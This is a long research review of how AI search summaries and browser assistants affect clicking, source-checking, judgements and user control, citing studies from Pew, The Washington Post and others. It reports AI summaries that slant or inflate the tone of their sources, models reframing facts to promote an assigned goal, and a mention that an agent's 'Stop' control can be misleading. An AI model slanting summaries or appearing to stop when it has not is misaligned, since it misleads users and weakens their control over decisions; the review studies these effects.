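A fall in clicks on ordinary results would matter less if people checked the AI summary against the pages it cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew Research Center's Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People opened a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

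Unlike Agarwal and Sen's paid volunteers, the panel was recruited to represent the country. But nobody was assigned to see or not see overviews, so the study can't show that overviews caused the differences, although the differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers didn't see the original results pages but collected them again on 10 and 11 April, when Google may have produced different overviews, and counted only the first three sources.

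Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of all clicks went to links inside the overviews. Pew's 1% is consistent with this because it is a share of visits, most of which involve no click. If the 8% applies to pages with an overview, where people made 0.38 clicks per search, it amounts to about three clicks per hundred searches. By either measure, nearly everyone who reads an overview opens none of its sources.

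People who use chatbots seldom go on to other sites either. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The numbers aren't quite comparable, since a session can contain many questions and some sessions, such as those spent drafting an email, give people no reason to visit a website.

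Click counts also leave out lighter forms of checking, such as holding the mouse over a reference, which often brings up a preview of the source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded both actions. The students held the mouse over references more often than they clicked them, but both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. The exact rates mean little with so few participants. Still, the students mostly judged accuracy without looking at the references, even though, unlike ordinary users, they had been told to assess it.

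*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims in AI overviews with the pages cited for them, using overviews from 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the remaining 7.0% didn't appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve, so some of those may have had support that the software missed. Claims that cited more reputable sources weren't much more reliable, so readers can't learn much about whether a page supports a claim by checking only that the source is a respected one.

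It can still be sensible not to open the sources, because most claims do have support and few people need to double-check a detail as minor as the depth of a couch. But unsupported claims look like supported ones, so readers can't tell which claims need checking and can only decide by how much is at stake.

Xu and colleagues also found that nearly 30% of the cited websites were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The summary therefore includes some sources that users would otherwise be unlikely to find. This could give them more to choose from, but so few people open the links that they mostly see these sources through the summary, for which the model selects what to take from each page.

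### The Washington Post experiment

People who click less may still take in more if the AI answers cover a wider range of information. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. It involved 37,561 readers who used the site's search box. Of these, 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles, and the other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

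Readers who got AI answers covered a wider range of topics and had more topics in common with one another. This is the opposite of the feared "filter bubble" the researchers were testing for, in which software narrows what each person sees and leaves people with little in common.

To measure this, the researchers had a statistical model describe each article as a mixture of 58 news topics. If a reader opens an article that is 60% about an election and 40% about the economy, the reader's totals for those topics go up by 0.6 and 0.4. An AI answer adds the average mixture of the articles it cites, and it does so as soon as it appears on the screen. From the totals the researchers calculated an "effective number of topics" for each reader:

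N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the reader's consumption that goes to topic i. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4, while someone who spends 70% on one topic and 10% on each of the other three scores only about 2.6.

The average score rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them. The ten most popular topics made up 41.1% of total consumption in the group without AI answers and 36.7% in the group with them. Consumption of the most widely read topics still rose by 69% per reader. Total consumption rose by 82%, so readers could have both more variety and more in common.

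These increases depend heavily on counting an answer as consumed when it appears. A displayed answer counts as much as an opened article, even if the reader barely glances at it. By the paper's figures, answers account for more than nine-tenths of the extra consumption. If only opened articles count, individual readers show no clear gain in variety, and the most widely read topics reach a slightly smaller share of readers with AI answers (35.1%) than without (36.9%). As a group, though, the readers with AI answers still opened articles on a somewhat broader and less popular set of topics. Total consumption also rose when the researchers measured it by word counts or by time spent on articles and search pages. They acknowledge that none of this shows how fully people read or understood the text.

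The newspaper handled the random assignment, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The disagreement with the Google studies comes mostly from what each study counts. At the Post, too, the share of searches that led to a click on the ordinary list was 21 percentage points lower, and people consumed 18% less article content per search. Agarwal and Sen would have recorded this as a loss. If they had instead counted every displayed overview as information consumed, their control group would almost certainly have come out ahead.

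Readers at the Post also behaved differently. About 14% of their searches with an AI answer led straight to a cited article, compared with Pew's 1% for Google. They also made 29% more searches, enough to raise their total article consumption by 6%. Perhaps they followed links more readily because the links led to a newspaper they had already chosen to visit, while a link in an AI Overview may lead to an unfamiliar site. People who search a newspaper's archive may also want to read at length, whereas many people who use Google want a single fact. The experiments didn't test these explanations, but the gap suggests that AI answers don't inevitably lead people to open few sources.

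Covering more topics also doesn't necessarily mean offering more options. Lee and colleagues point out that a summary may leave out qualifications, favour certain accounts or hide disagreement. It could cover five topics and give only one side of each. A measure like theirs would count forty couches as one topic, so an answer that named only one couch would score no lower than one that listed all forty.

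### Searches that end well without a click

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website. That figure includes both people who found what they needed on the results page and people who gave up. Search researchers have long called the first outcome "good abandonment", as when a buyer looks up the usual depth of a couch, reads the answer and closes the tab.

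It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether a search succeeded. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Microsoft tries to do it. Trained judges watched video recordings of whole search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these percentages don't describe ordinary searches, but they do show that a search can succeed without a click or fail despite one.

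Microsoft then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from signals the company can record automatically. For a search without a click, the good signs are that the person spent some time on the results page, didn't scroll down at once or scan far down the page, and didn't then reword the question as if struggling. No single signal is enough. For example, a long stay may mean that someone is reading the answer with interest or that they can't find it.

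The model's balanced accuracy on searches without a click was 0.68. This is the average of its success rates on good and bad abandonments, so guessing would score 0.5. An earlier rule scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The model is useful for comparing two versions of a search page across many thousands of users, where errors about individuals matter less. It is much too unreliable for judging whether a particular person got what they came for.

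Clicks are also hard to interpret. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, note that someone who reads an AI summary and then spends a long time on a website may have found the summary inadequate, or so interesting that they wanted more. Their system uses a language model to interpret each action in light of the question and the pages involved. On 1,318 searches from a commercial search engine, its predictions correlated at 0.46 with users' satisfaction ratings and were off by about one point on average on a five-point scale. The system did better than every other method the researchers tried, but it left most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

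Even a perfect detector of good abandonment would not measure whether the answer was true. Microsoft's judges inferred success from people's behavior, and someone who reads a wrong measurement, believes it and stops searching behaves just like someone who reads the right one.

### Clicks, checking and deciding

Click data support a fairly firm conclusion that people, at least on Google, rarely compare an AI Overview with the pages it cites. They may check the answer in other ways, by drawing on what they already know, reading an ordinary result or asking someone, but they can't discover that a source fails to support a claim if they never open it. Clicking on a source doesn't prove that they checked the claim, since they may have wanted a picture or a price.

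Browsing logs don't show whether people made their own decisions. Suppose one couch buyer reads an overview about fabrics, opens nothing, and chooses linen because velvet reminds her of her grandmother's house. Another opens the first three results, finds the same couch recommended in all of them, and orders it. The logs would show the second buyer doing more research, but the first buyer's choice depended more on her own reasons. The logs lack the information needed to apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test, because they don't record the buyers' reasons or what each buyer would have chosen if those reasons had been different.

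People who click more may still rely on Google to choose what they read. When Agarwal and Sen's extension hid an overview at the top of the page, the first ordinary result gained the most, going from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search. Much of the attention moved from Google's own text to the link Google had ranked first, though people who clicked that link could at least read a whole page by someone else.

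To study the decisions themselves, researchers would have to record what people chose. Sen told Seufert that the extension couldn't show whether anyone bought more or less. Researchers also can't tell from clicks whether a summary changed someone's opinion. They would need a controlled experiment for that.

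## Controlled experiments: how AI summaries change judgements

In a controlled experiment on summaries, researchers show people a page, randomly choose who also gets an AI summary, and then ask what they think. In most of the experiments run since 2025, the summaries changed people's judgements. We can learn little about control from that alone, because a good summary should change minds. If a buyer learns from a summary that a couch's legs tend to break, and buys a different couch, the summary has helped the buyer decide.

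### Informing and steering

A summary informs people if it moves them towards the judgement they would have reached by reading the sources carefully themselves. It steers them if it moves them somewhere else. Steering doesn't require a false statement. Suppose ten buyers have reviewed a grey couch. Eight found it comfortable, six liked the washable covers, and three had a leg break within a year. All four of these summaries are true:

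| Approach | Summary |
|---|---|
| Proportionate | Most buyers find the couch comfortable and like its washable covers. Three in ten had a leg break within a year. |
| Selection | Most buyers find the couch comfortable and like its washable covers. |
| Order | Three in ten buyers had a leg break within a year. Most find the couch comfortable and like its washable covers. |
| Tone | Buyers enjoy the comfort and the easy-care covers, though a few had trouble with a leg. |

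The selective version leaves out the fact most likely to change the decision. The reordered version has the same facts as the proportionate one but opens with the breakages, and people tend to give extra weight to what they read first. The last version calls a broken leg "trouble". None of these versions contains a factual error.

The proportionate version isn't neutral for everyone, either. Someone furnishing a flat for six months may not care about the legs, and someone with a dog may want to read about the covers first. So researchers have no single correct version to compare a summary with, but they can keep the sources the same and change only the summary. If readers then reach different judgements, the difference can't have come from the sources.

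### Opposite summaries of the same results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults. The researchers preregistered it by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

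A control group of 396 people saw only the twelve results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the summary from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy.

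| Outcome | Benefit summary compared with none | Harm summary compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 points (d = 0.25) | −0.40 points (d = −0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 points (d = 0.09), not significant | −0.35 points (d = −0.21) |
| Policy | +0.06 points (d = 0.04), not significant | −0.34 points (d = −0.23) |

Here d is the difference divided by the typical spread of people's answers. These effects are small by the usual standards. With d = 0.25, the average person who saw a benefit summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

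Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. This conclusion comes from testing the benefit and harm effects together, a method they adopted after preregistering the study. When they tested the effects separately, the benefit summaries changed only attitudes. The paper describes higher policy scores as more support for restrictions, which would mean that warnings about raw milk made people less willing to restrict it. The researchers interpret the result the opposite way, so they presumably reversed the scale.

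In the most informative comparison, people who read a summary of benefits ended up about 0.77 points more favourable than people who read a summary of harms, roughly half the typical spread. Both groups had the same twelve results in front of them, and the same evidence can't support both shifts, so the summaries must have steered at least one group.

This shows what a deliberately one-sided summary can do, but not what ordinary summaries do, since no group received a balanced one. It also doesn't show which group ended up closer to the truth. A page with four results for raw milk and four against it may make the risks look more disputed than they are, so a one-sided warning could have left some readers better informed than the control group.

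A summary's placement mattered less than its content. Summaries at the top changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but when the researchers analysed the two kinds of content separately, the difference was clear only for harm summaries (0.26 points). Placement had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support.

Benefit summaries influenced people who knew little about the topic more than people who knew a lot, while harm summaries influenced both groups about equally. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence, although this varied with the outcome. The researchers asked about familiarity and trust only after participants had seen the page, so the page may have affected those answers too. Even so, the pattern is a concern for control, because people who know little about a topic are the least able to notice what a summary leaves out.

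### When the summary and the reviews disagree

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how people combine a summary with the material it is supposed to condense. In their preregistered experiment, 278 American participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags from Amazon, imagining that a friend had asked them to buy each product.

Participants first saw the seller's description of each product, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of those two they hadn't seen. After each of these three stages, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings.

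The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version about the same features. For example, the positive camera summary described a fast autofocus and a smooth menu, and the negative one described a slow autofocus and a clunky menu. The four reviews were either positive (two five-star and two four-star) or negative (two one-star and two two-star), and were shown without their stars. Each participant saw all four combinations of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews, one per product.

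On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction, but the average hides large differences. The paper's statistical model implies these shifts for someone with an average rating beforehand:

| Shift in attitude towards the summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

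Negative summaries were far more influential, especially when they came first. This may be partly because sellers' descriptions are flattering, and someone who already rates a camera 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point but down by three.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people mostly followed the reviews, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 23% after they read the reviews. Reviews also had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary. The researchers conclude that people anchor on the source they read first and that only reviews can change that initial judgement. The results also fit a simpler description, in which people give reviews about the same weight whenever they read them, but give a summary much less weight if they have already read reviews.

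Following the reviews instead of the AI summary isn't always the better choice. Amazon's summaries are supposed to reflect many customers, so four angry reviews are weak evidence against a favourable summary. The reviews may simply be more vivid. One negative camera review came from a photographer whose shutter jammed during a shoot, which is hard to forget but may not be typical. The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether anyone relied on either source appropriately.

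The order effect is also only partly evidence of steering, because someone who has already read four reviews has less to learn from a summary and can reasonably be moved less by it. Comparing final ratings would be a cleaner test, since both groups have then read the same material and any difference must come from the order. The paper's main models are instead of the change after each source.

People weren't very good at recognising what had influenced them. Participants usually ranked the reviews as the most helpful source. In 28% of cases they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their attitude more, while the reverse happened in about 5%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a source can be influential without being helpful. Still, it suggests that people's sense of control may be unreliable here, and someone who believes they ignored the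 summary has no reason to correct for its influence.

The experiment also showed all participants the reviews. On real pages, reviews can correct a summary only if people read them, and people rarely open the sources behind Google's AI Overviews.

### How often summaries change the tone

Both experiments used summaries that researchers had made one-sided on purpose, so they don't measure how often ordinary summaries distort their sources. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model then labelled each review and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's for 14.5% to 16% of the reviews with three of the models and for 34.5% with the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. For news interviews,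 the range was 22% to 26%. The most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to tone down praise.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-3.5 and early versions of Meta's Llama 3. When peer reviewers asked for newer models, Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, which changed the label for 27.8% and 26.5% of the product reviews. The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports an average of 26.42% across all the models tested. It would be risky to conclude that summaries were getting worse, because the first version of the paper describes the product reviews as a random sample, while the reply to the peer reviewers describes them as the 1,000 longest.

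Some of the changes may also be harmless or not real. The labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings in 92% of cases, so its mistakes probably account for some of the apparent changes. Even a real change can be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. The model labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary ends with the return, which is arguably the most important thing in the review. One peer reviewer objected that changes in emphasis can be fair editorial judgement, and that the researchers hadn't checked whether human summarisers do better. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep its writer's sentiment, but the tablet example shows that this sentiment can be hard to determine.

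Later studies use different methods, so their results can't extend this series, but they cover newer systems and summaries in actual use. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels, collected in November 2025, with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was generally larger for hotels with lower ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

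The size of this gap depends on the tool used to measure it, a program that scores the emotional tone of words. A few furious reviews can pull down a hotel's average, while a single paragraph with mostly good points and one bad one may still score close to 1. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, also asked whether other ways of measuring sentiment would give the same result, and warned against generalising from one platform. Still, the summaries measured are ones that real travellers see.

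Selection can unintentionally favour dishonest sellers. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries over-represent fake reviews because the summaries are built around themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. Another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, reports that sellers who manipulate reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and that their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries. A couch buyer who read such a summary would be relying partly on fake reviews.

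*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they tend to pull the framing towards the centre when summarising political news. A reader might not realise that the original article took a side. Another AI model scored the framing, so the result depends partly on what that model classifies as centrist.

The most recent of these studies, *JANUS* (2026), examined how twelve models alter factual material when given a goal to promote. All twelve changed the framing to suit the goal, and seven changed the emphasis. The models also made large changes to the order of the facts but left out relatively few. DeepSeek v4 distorted the material most on average, and OpenAI's GPT models least. A check that only counts how many facts survive could therefore miss much of the distortion. Because the models had been given a goal, the results don't show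 how often ordinary summaries are slanted. They are more relevant to a shopping assistant whose maker earns money from certain sales.

### From distorted text to purchases

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether changes in tone affect decisions. They recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

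This design distinguishes steering readers from informing them especially well, because it compares the summary's effect with that of the original text. However, the difference of 32 percentage points applies only to badly distorted summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. The article's opening claim that customers are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a chatbot's summary is therefore misleading about summaries in general.

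All of these participants made hypothetical choices, and the mock pages differed from real browsing in other ways. Xu and colleagues' participants didn't choose the question, couldn't click on anything, and saw invented web addresses instead of sites they might know and trust. Real users often search with an opinion in mind, which affects how they word the question and read the answer. These differences could make the measured effects too large, since people who could open a trusted site might resist the summary, or too small, since people in a hurry might read nothing else.

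A single exposure also can't show how long an effect lasts. Participants gave their opinions a minute or two after reading, and a shift of 0.4 points may be gone by the next day. Someone who reads AI summaries every day might shift further with each one, or might learn to be more careful after buying a bad couch. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and record what they do.

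Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, studied real decisions over a longer period. They ran an experiment from November 2024 to August 2025 on an Asian car-shopping website, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. They randomly assigned 152,634 visitors to one of seven versions of the site's product pages. One version had no review summary. The other six had either a balanced or a positive-only summary, which was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human editor, or left unlabelled.

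With a balanced summary that had no label, shoppers asked for a dealer consultation on 2.51% of the cars they viewed, almost the same as the 2.49% without any summary. When the summary left out the car's weaknesses, the figure rose to 2.70%. This is evidence that choosing what a summary includes can steer real behaviour, though the effect is small. The positive-only summary didn't clearly increase purchases, perhaps because shoppers learned about the weaknesses before they paid.

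The labels had less consistent effects. Attributing the balanced summary to AI raised consultations to 2.97% but reduced purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that people find an AI summary more credible, so its praise encourages consultations and its warnings discourage purchases. Holtz doubts the effect is general, because the experiment compared many groups and the pattern appears in only a couple of them. The purchase numbers are also very small for an experiment of this size.

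A car shopper has a consultation, and usually some time, between reading the summary and paying. Someone who asks a browser agent to find a couch and fill the cart may have only the order page in between, which gives a one-sided summary more influence over what they buy.

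## Trials of prototype assistants that suggest and share the work

Researchers who build their own browser assistant can log each suggestion it makes and what the user does next. Outsiders can't get this information from Google's logs. Trials of such prototypes are usually small, and the inventors often run the trials themselves.

### A search assistant that learns from its user

*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* describes an assistant that Zerhoudi and Granitzer built as a Firefox extension. It follows a person's web searches and occasionally suggests a next step. Everything, including the language model, runs on the person's own computer, so no browsing data leaves the machine. The person also has control over the data because they can switch off the logging or delete the log.

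The extension records search queries, clicks on results and the time spent on each page. It uses these to work out what the person is doing, such as looking at results or reading a page. A small neural network then assigns a probability to each next action: clicking one of the top ten results, going back to the results, or entering a broader, narrower or reworded query. Until it has learned something about the person, the network uses a general pattern, such as "exploratory" or "lookup", that the researchers derived from old AOL search logs.

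The extension prompts a language model to write a short suggestion based on the most probable next action and the last query. The model has about 2.7 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run in a browser. If the network predicts that a buyer who typed "grey couch" will narrow the search, the model might suggest adding a width. The extension makes no suggestion when the next step is an obvious click or when the network's prediction is very uncertain.

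The person can accept or dismiss each suggestion, and the network learns from the response:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · fₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

- **θ** stands for the network's adjustable numbers, before (t) and after (t+1) the update.
- **πθ(aₜ | sₜ)** is the probability that the network gives to action aₜ, the one behind the suggestion, in situation sₜ.
- **∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)** is the direction in which to change θ to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest.
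- **fₜ** is the feedback, +1 if the person accepts the suggestion and −1 if they dismiss it.
- **α** is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Here it is 0.01.

Accepting a suggestion therefore makes the network more likely to predict the same kind of action in the same situation, and dismissing it makes that prediction less likely. In a simplified version with two possible actions and one adjustable score for each, one acceptance would raise an action's probability from 40% to about 40.3%. A user would have to accept or dismiss the same kind of suggestion many times before the predictions changed much.

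### What the acceptance rate shows

The trial involved 18 people aged 21 to 32 from one university, who used the extension on their own laptops for three weeks. Suggestions were off in the first week and on in the other two. The average query grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms, and the average session shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. Zerhoudi and Granitzer interpret this as a gain in efficiency. They may be right, but the trial had no parallel control group, and participants may have had easier things to look up in the last two weeks. Shorter sessions could also mean that people settled for less, rather than that they found what they wanted sooner.

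Participants accepted 36.4% of the suggestions. Zerhoudi and Granitzer take this as a sign that "users maintained their agency" and evaluated the suggestions instead of passively accepting them. The figure shows that not everyone accepted every suggestion, but an approval rate is the same whether people pick the best third of the suggestions or click on a third at random. Zerhoudi and Granitzer could have tested for this by planting errors in the suggestions and checking whether participants rejected them.

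The rate may also depend more on the suggestions than on the people. After adapting to a person, the network predicted the next action correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of the two general patterns. Most of its predictions were still wrong, and dismissing an irrelevant suggestion takes little judgement. People would presumably accept more suggestions from a network that predicted their intentions more accurately, but it would be odd to conclude from this that they had lost agency.

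Another problem is that the update rule treats acceptance as evidence of what the person tends to do. If the couch buyer accepts "add a width" only because it's there and looks sensible, the network becomes more likely to predict a narrower query. The extension then makes more suggestions like it, and the buyer has more chances to accept. After a while the prediction may be accurate partly because the extension keeps prompting the behaviour it predicts.

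The accuracy test can't rule this out. It used the first 80% of each person's actions from the two weeks with suggestions to adapt the network and the last 20% to test it, so suggestions may have prompted some of the actions that the network "predicted". Testing the adapted network on another week without suggestions would have been more informative. The updates were so small that the effect over two weeks was probably slight, and narrowing a query is a harmless habit to encourage. The same loop would matter more in a shopping assistant that learned over years which products people accept.

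### Suggestions that people follow without clicking

Huang and Narechania (2026), in *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web*, tested WebSeek, an extension that collects data from web pages in tables and charts on a shared canvas. If a user copies the first two products from a shop's list, WebSeek suggests more rows, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. Larger suggestions, such as merging two tables, appear in a side panel with the steps described. The user can also give instructions in a chat or edit everything by hand. A "source" button opens the page an entry came from and highlights the entry. A couch buyer could put forty couches in one table, sort them by width and check any figure against the shop's listing.

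Fifteen students tried WebSeek on two tasks. In the first, they checked a claim that GDP predicts a country's Olympic success better than population does, using two tables to which the researchers had added gaps and inconsistencies. The claim was true, and 12 of the 15 students said so. One of the others had corrupted a column while cleaning the data. The other two made the right charts but misread them, which more access to the data would not have prevented.

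In the second task, the students chose a computer monitor costing no more than 1,000 Hong Kong dollars. They used different criteria, and two invented their own scoring formulas, so they decided for themselves what mattered. But only one student compared products from more than one shopping site. For the others, the options still depended on what a single site stocked and how it ranked its listings.

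The students spent 67.1% of their time working by hand, which Huang and Narechania interpret as a strong preference for manual control. The interviews partly support this, since students said they worked by hand when accuracy mattered or when they were still exploring. But manual work is also slower. One press of Tab can fill several rows, so a student who relied on the AI for most of the data could still spend most of their time doing the rest by hand.

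Students applied side-panel suggestions in only 13.8% of sessions, but some read a suggestion and then did the same thing by hand. One explained, "I saw its suggestion, but I subconsciously did it manually anyway." A log would record that suggestion as ignored. The same may have happened in Zerhoudi and Granitzer's trial. A person who dismissed "add a width" and then typed a width would have followed the advice, but the dismissal would have lowered the acceptance rate and counted as a −1 in the update rule.

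### Who takes the steps and who decides

With CowPilot, an extension for Chrome, a person and an agent take turns on the same task. The agent highlights its next action and explains it, then carries it out after at most five seconds unless the person objects. The person can reject the action, take over for as long as they like and then hand the task back. The agent can see what the person did in the meantime. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, tested it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a standard set of tests for web agents, with two language models:

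| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

People working with GPT-4o took only 15.2% of the steps, and together they succeeded on 95% of the tasks, compared with 89% for people working alone. That difference is fewer than two tasks out of 27, so it is weak evidence that working with the agent improved the success rate. The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system better than any customer would. Huq and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which they tested the agent alone and with a person may have affected the comparison. The models are now old, and current agents would need less help.

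The 15.2% figure reflects how much clicking and typing the agent saved its user. It doesn't measure who made the decisions, because some steps matter much more than others. Suppose ordering a couch takes eight steps and the buyer takes only one, choosing from a list of forty couches. The buyer's share is 12.5%, but it includes the main decision. If the agent instead chooses the couch in three steps and the buyer fills in five fields of the order form, the buyer's share is 62.5%, but the agent has made the main decision.

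People took 47% of the steps with Llama, three times their share with GPT-4o, because they had to make up for the weaker model's more frequent failures. Huq and colleagues report that people often stepped in when the agent was stuck or had done something plainly wrong, such as opening "Customers" when looking for an order. These repairs were made in tasks that already had a set goal, so they provide little evidence of whether people could express a preference.

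The five-second rule also makes the agent's share hard to interpret. If the person doesn't object in time, the log records the step as the agent's, whether the person agreed with it, was unsure or was looking elsewhere. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes CowCorpus, a collection of tasks done jointly by people and agents, which is based on CowPilot's logs. Such records would be better evidence about control if people also noted why they stepped in and whether they had considered the steps they let pass.

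### Controls that do nothing

Behaviour is hard to interpret, but people can also be asked how much in control they felt. The students who tried WebSeek rated their sense of control at an average of 5.80 out of 7 for the fact-check and 5.53 for the monitor. These ratings may not reflect how much control they actually had, because in research on social media, people could respond well to controls that had no real effect.

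In *The illusion of control* (2018), people browsed a social media feed with or without settings that supposedly adjusted it. They were more satisfied when the settings were there, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting's effect was random. The main result is about satisfaction, although the study is well known as evidence about control.

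Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the idea again with 762 American adults, who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some got a slider that filtered posts by popularity, while others got an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in the original study.

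Using the sham slider seemed to raise people's sense of control, with the estimated probability of a high rating rising from 8% to 12%. The working slider had no larger effect. These estimates are uncertain, and people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Still, people's ratings did not distinguish those with a working slider from those with a sham one.

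Hsu and colleagues suggest that the question's ambiguity is part of the problem. Someone who agrees with "I felt in control" may mean that they could have changed the feed, or that they did change it. In a follow-up with regular Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also reported more control than people without one, which fits the first meaning.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really improved their chances. This is compatible with the slider results, since expecting a better outcome is different from feeling in control. How easily people can see what their choice does may also matter. Picking one of two equivalent lottery tickets fairly obviously won't help, but a minute with a feed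 is little time to discover that a filter is fake.

In a browser, a user can usually see whether pressing "Stop" stopped the agent, although Gemini Spark shows that this can be misleading. An instruction such as "prefer small shops" is much harder to check because the user would have to know which shops the agent would have picked without it, so high ratings for that kind of control should count for less.

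WebSeek's ratings probably reflect some real power to change the outcome, since the students could see their own edits take effect. But the trial had no comparison system, and an average doesn't show whether the three students who got the fact-check wrong felt less in control than the rest. A stronger test would give some participants a version with a control that did nothing. If they gave the same ratings as everyone else, the questionnaire would not be measuring power to change the outcome. It would also help to ask participants separately whether they could have changed the result and whether they had.

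### Keeping the options in view

These prototypes show that a browser assistant can do much of the tedious work without hiding the information a decision is based on. The students learned to use WebSeek with only a short tutorial and a ten-minute warm-up, and all of them finished both tasks. In a separate technical test, its suggestions did what they described in 97.2% of cases, though the test used web pages generated by a language model, and these may be simpler than live pages.

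Jiang and Xia (2026), in *Orca*, took the idea further with a prototype browser that lays out many pages side by side on one canvas. The user can open a batch of links at once, send agents to work on several pages in parallel and ask for a summary of any selection. Someone buying a couch could have agents look up delivery dates on six shops' pages while keeping all six in view. The eight people who tried Orca explored more widely, and they valued being able to hand over some of the work while keeping control of the sources. The trial was too small to show whether they made better choices, but it does show that people can delegate work to agents while the other pages stay visible.

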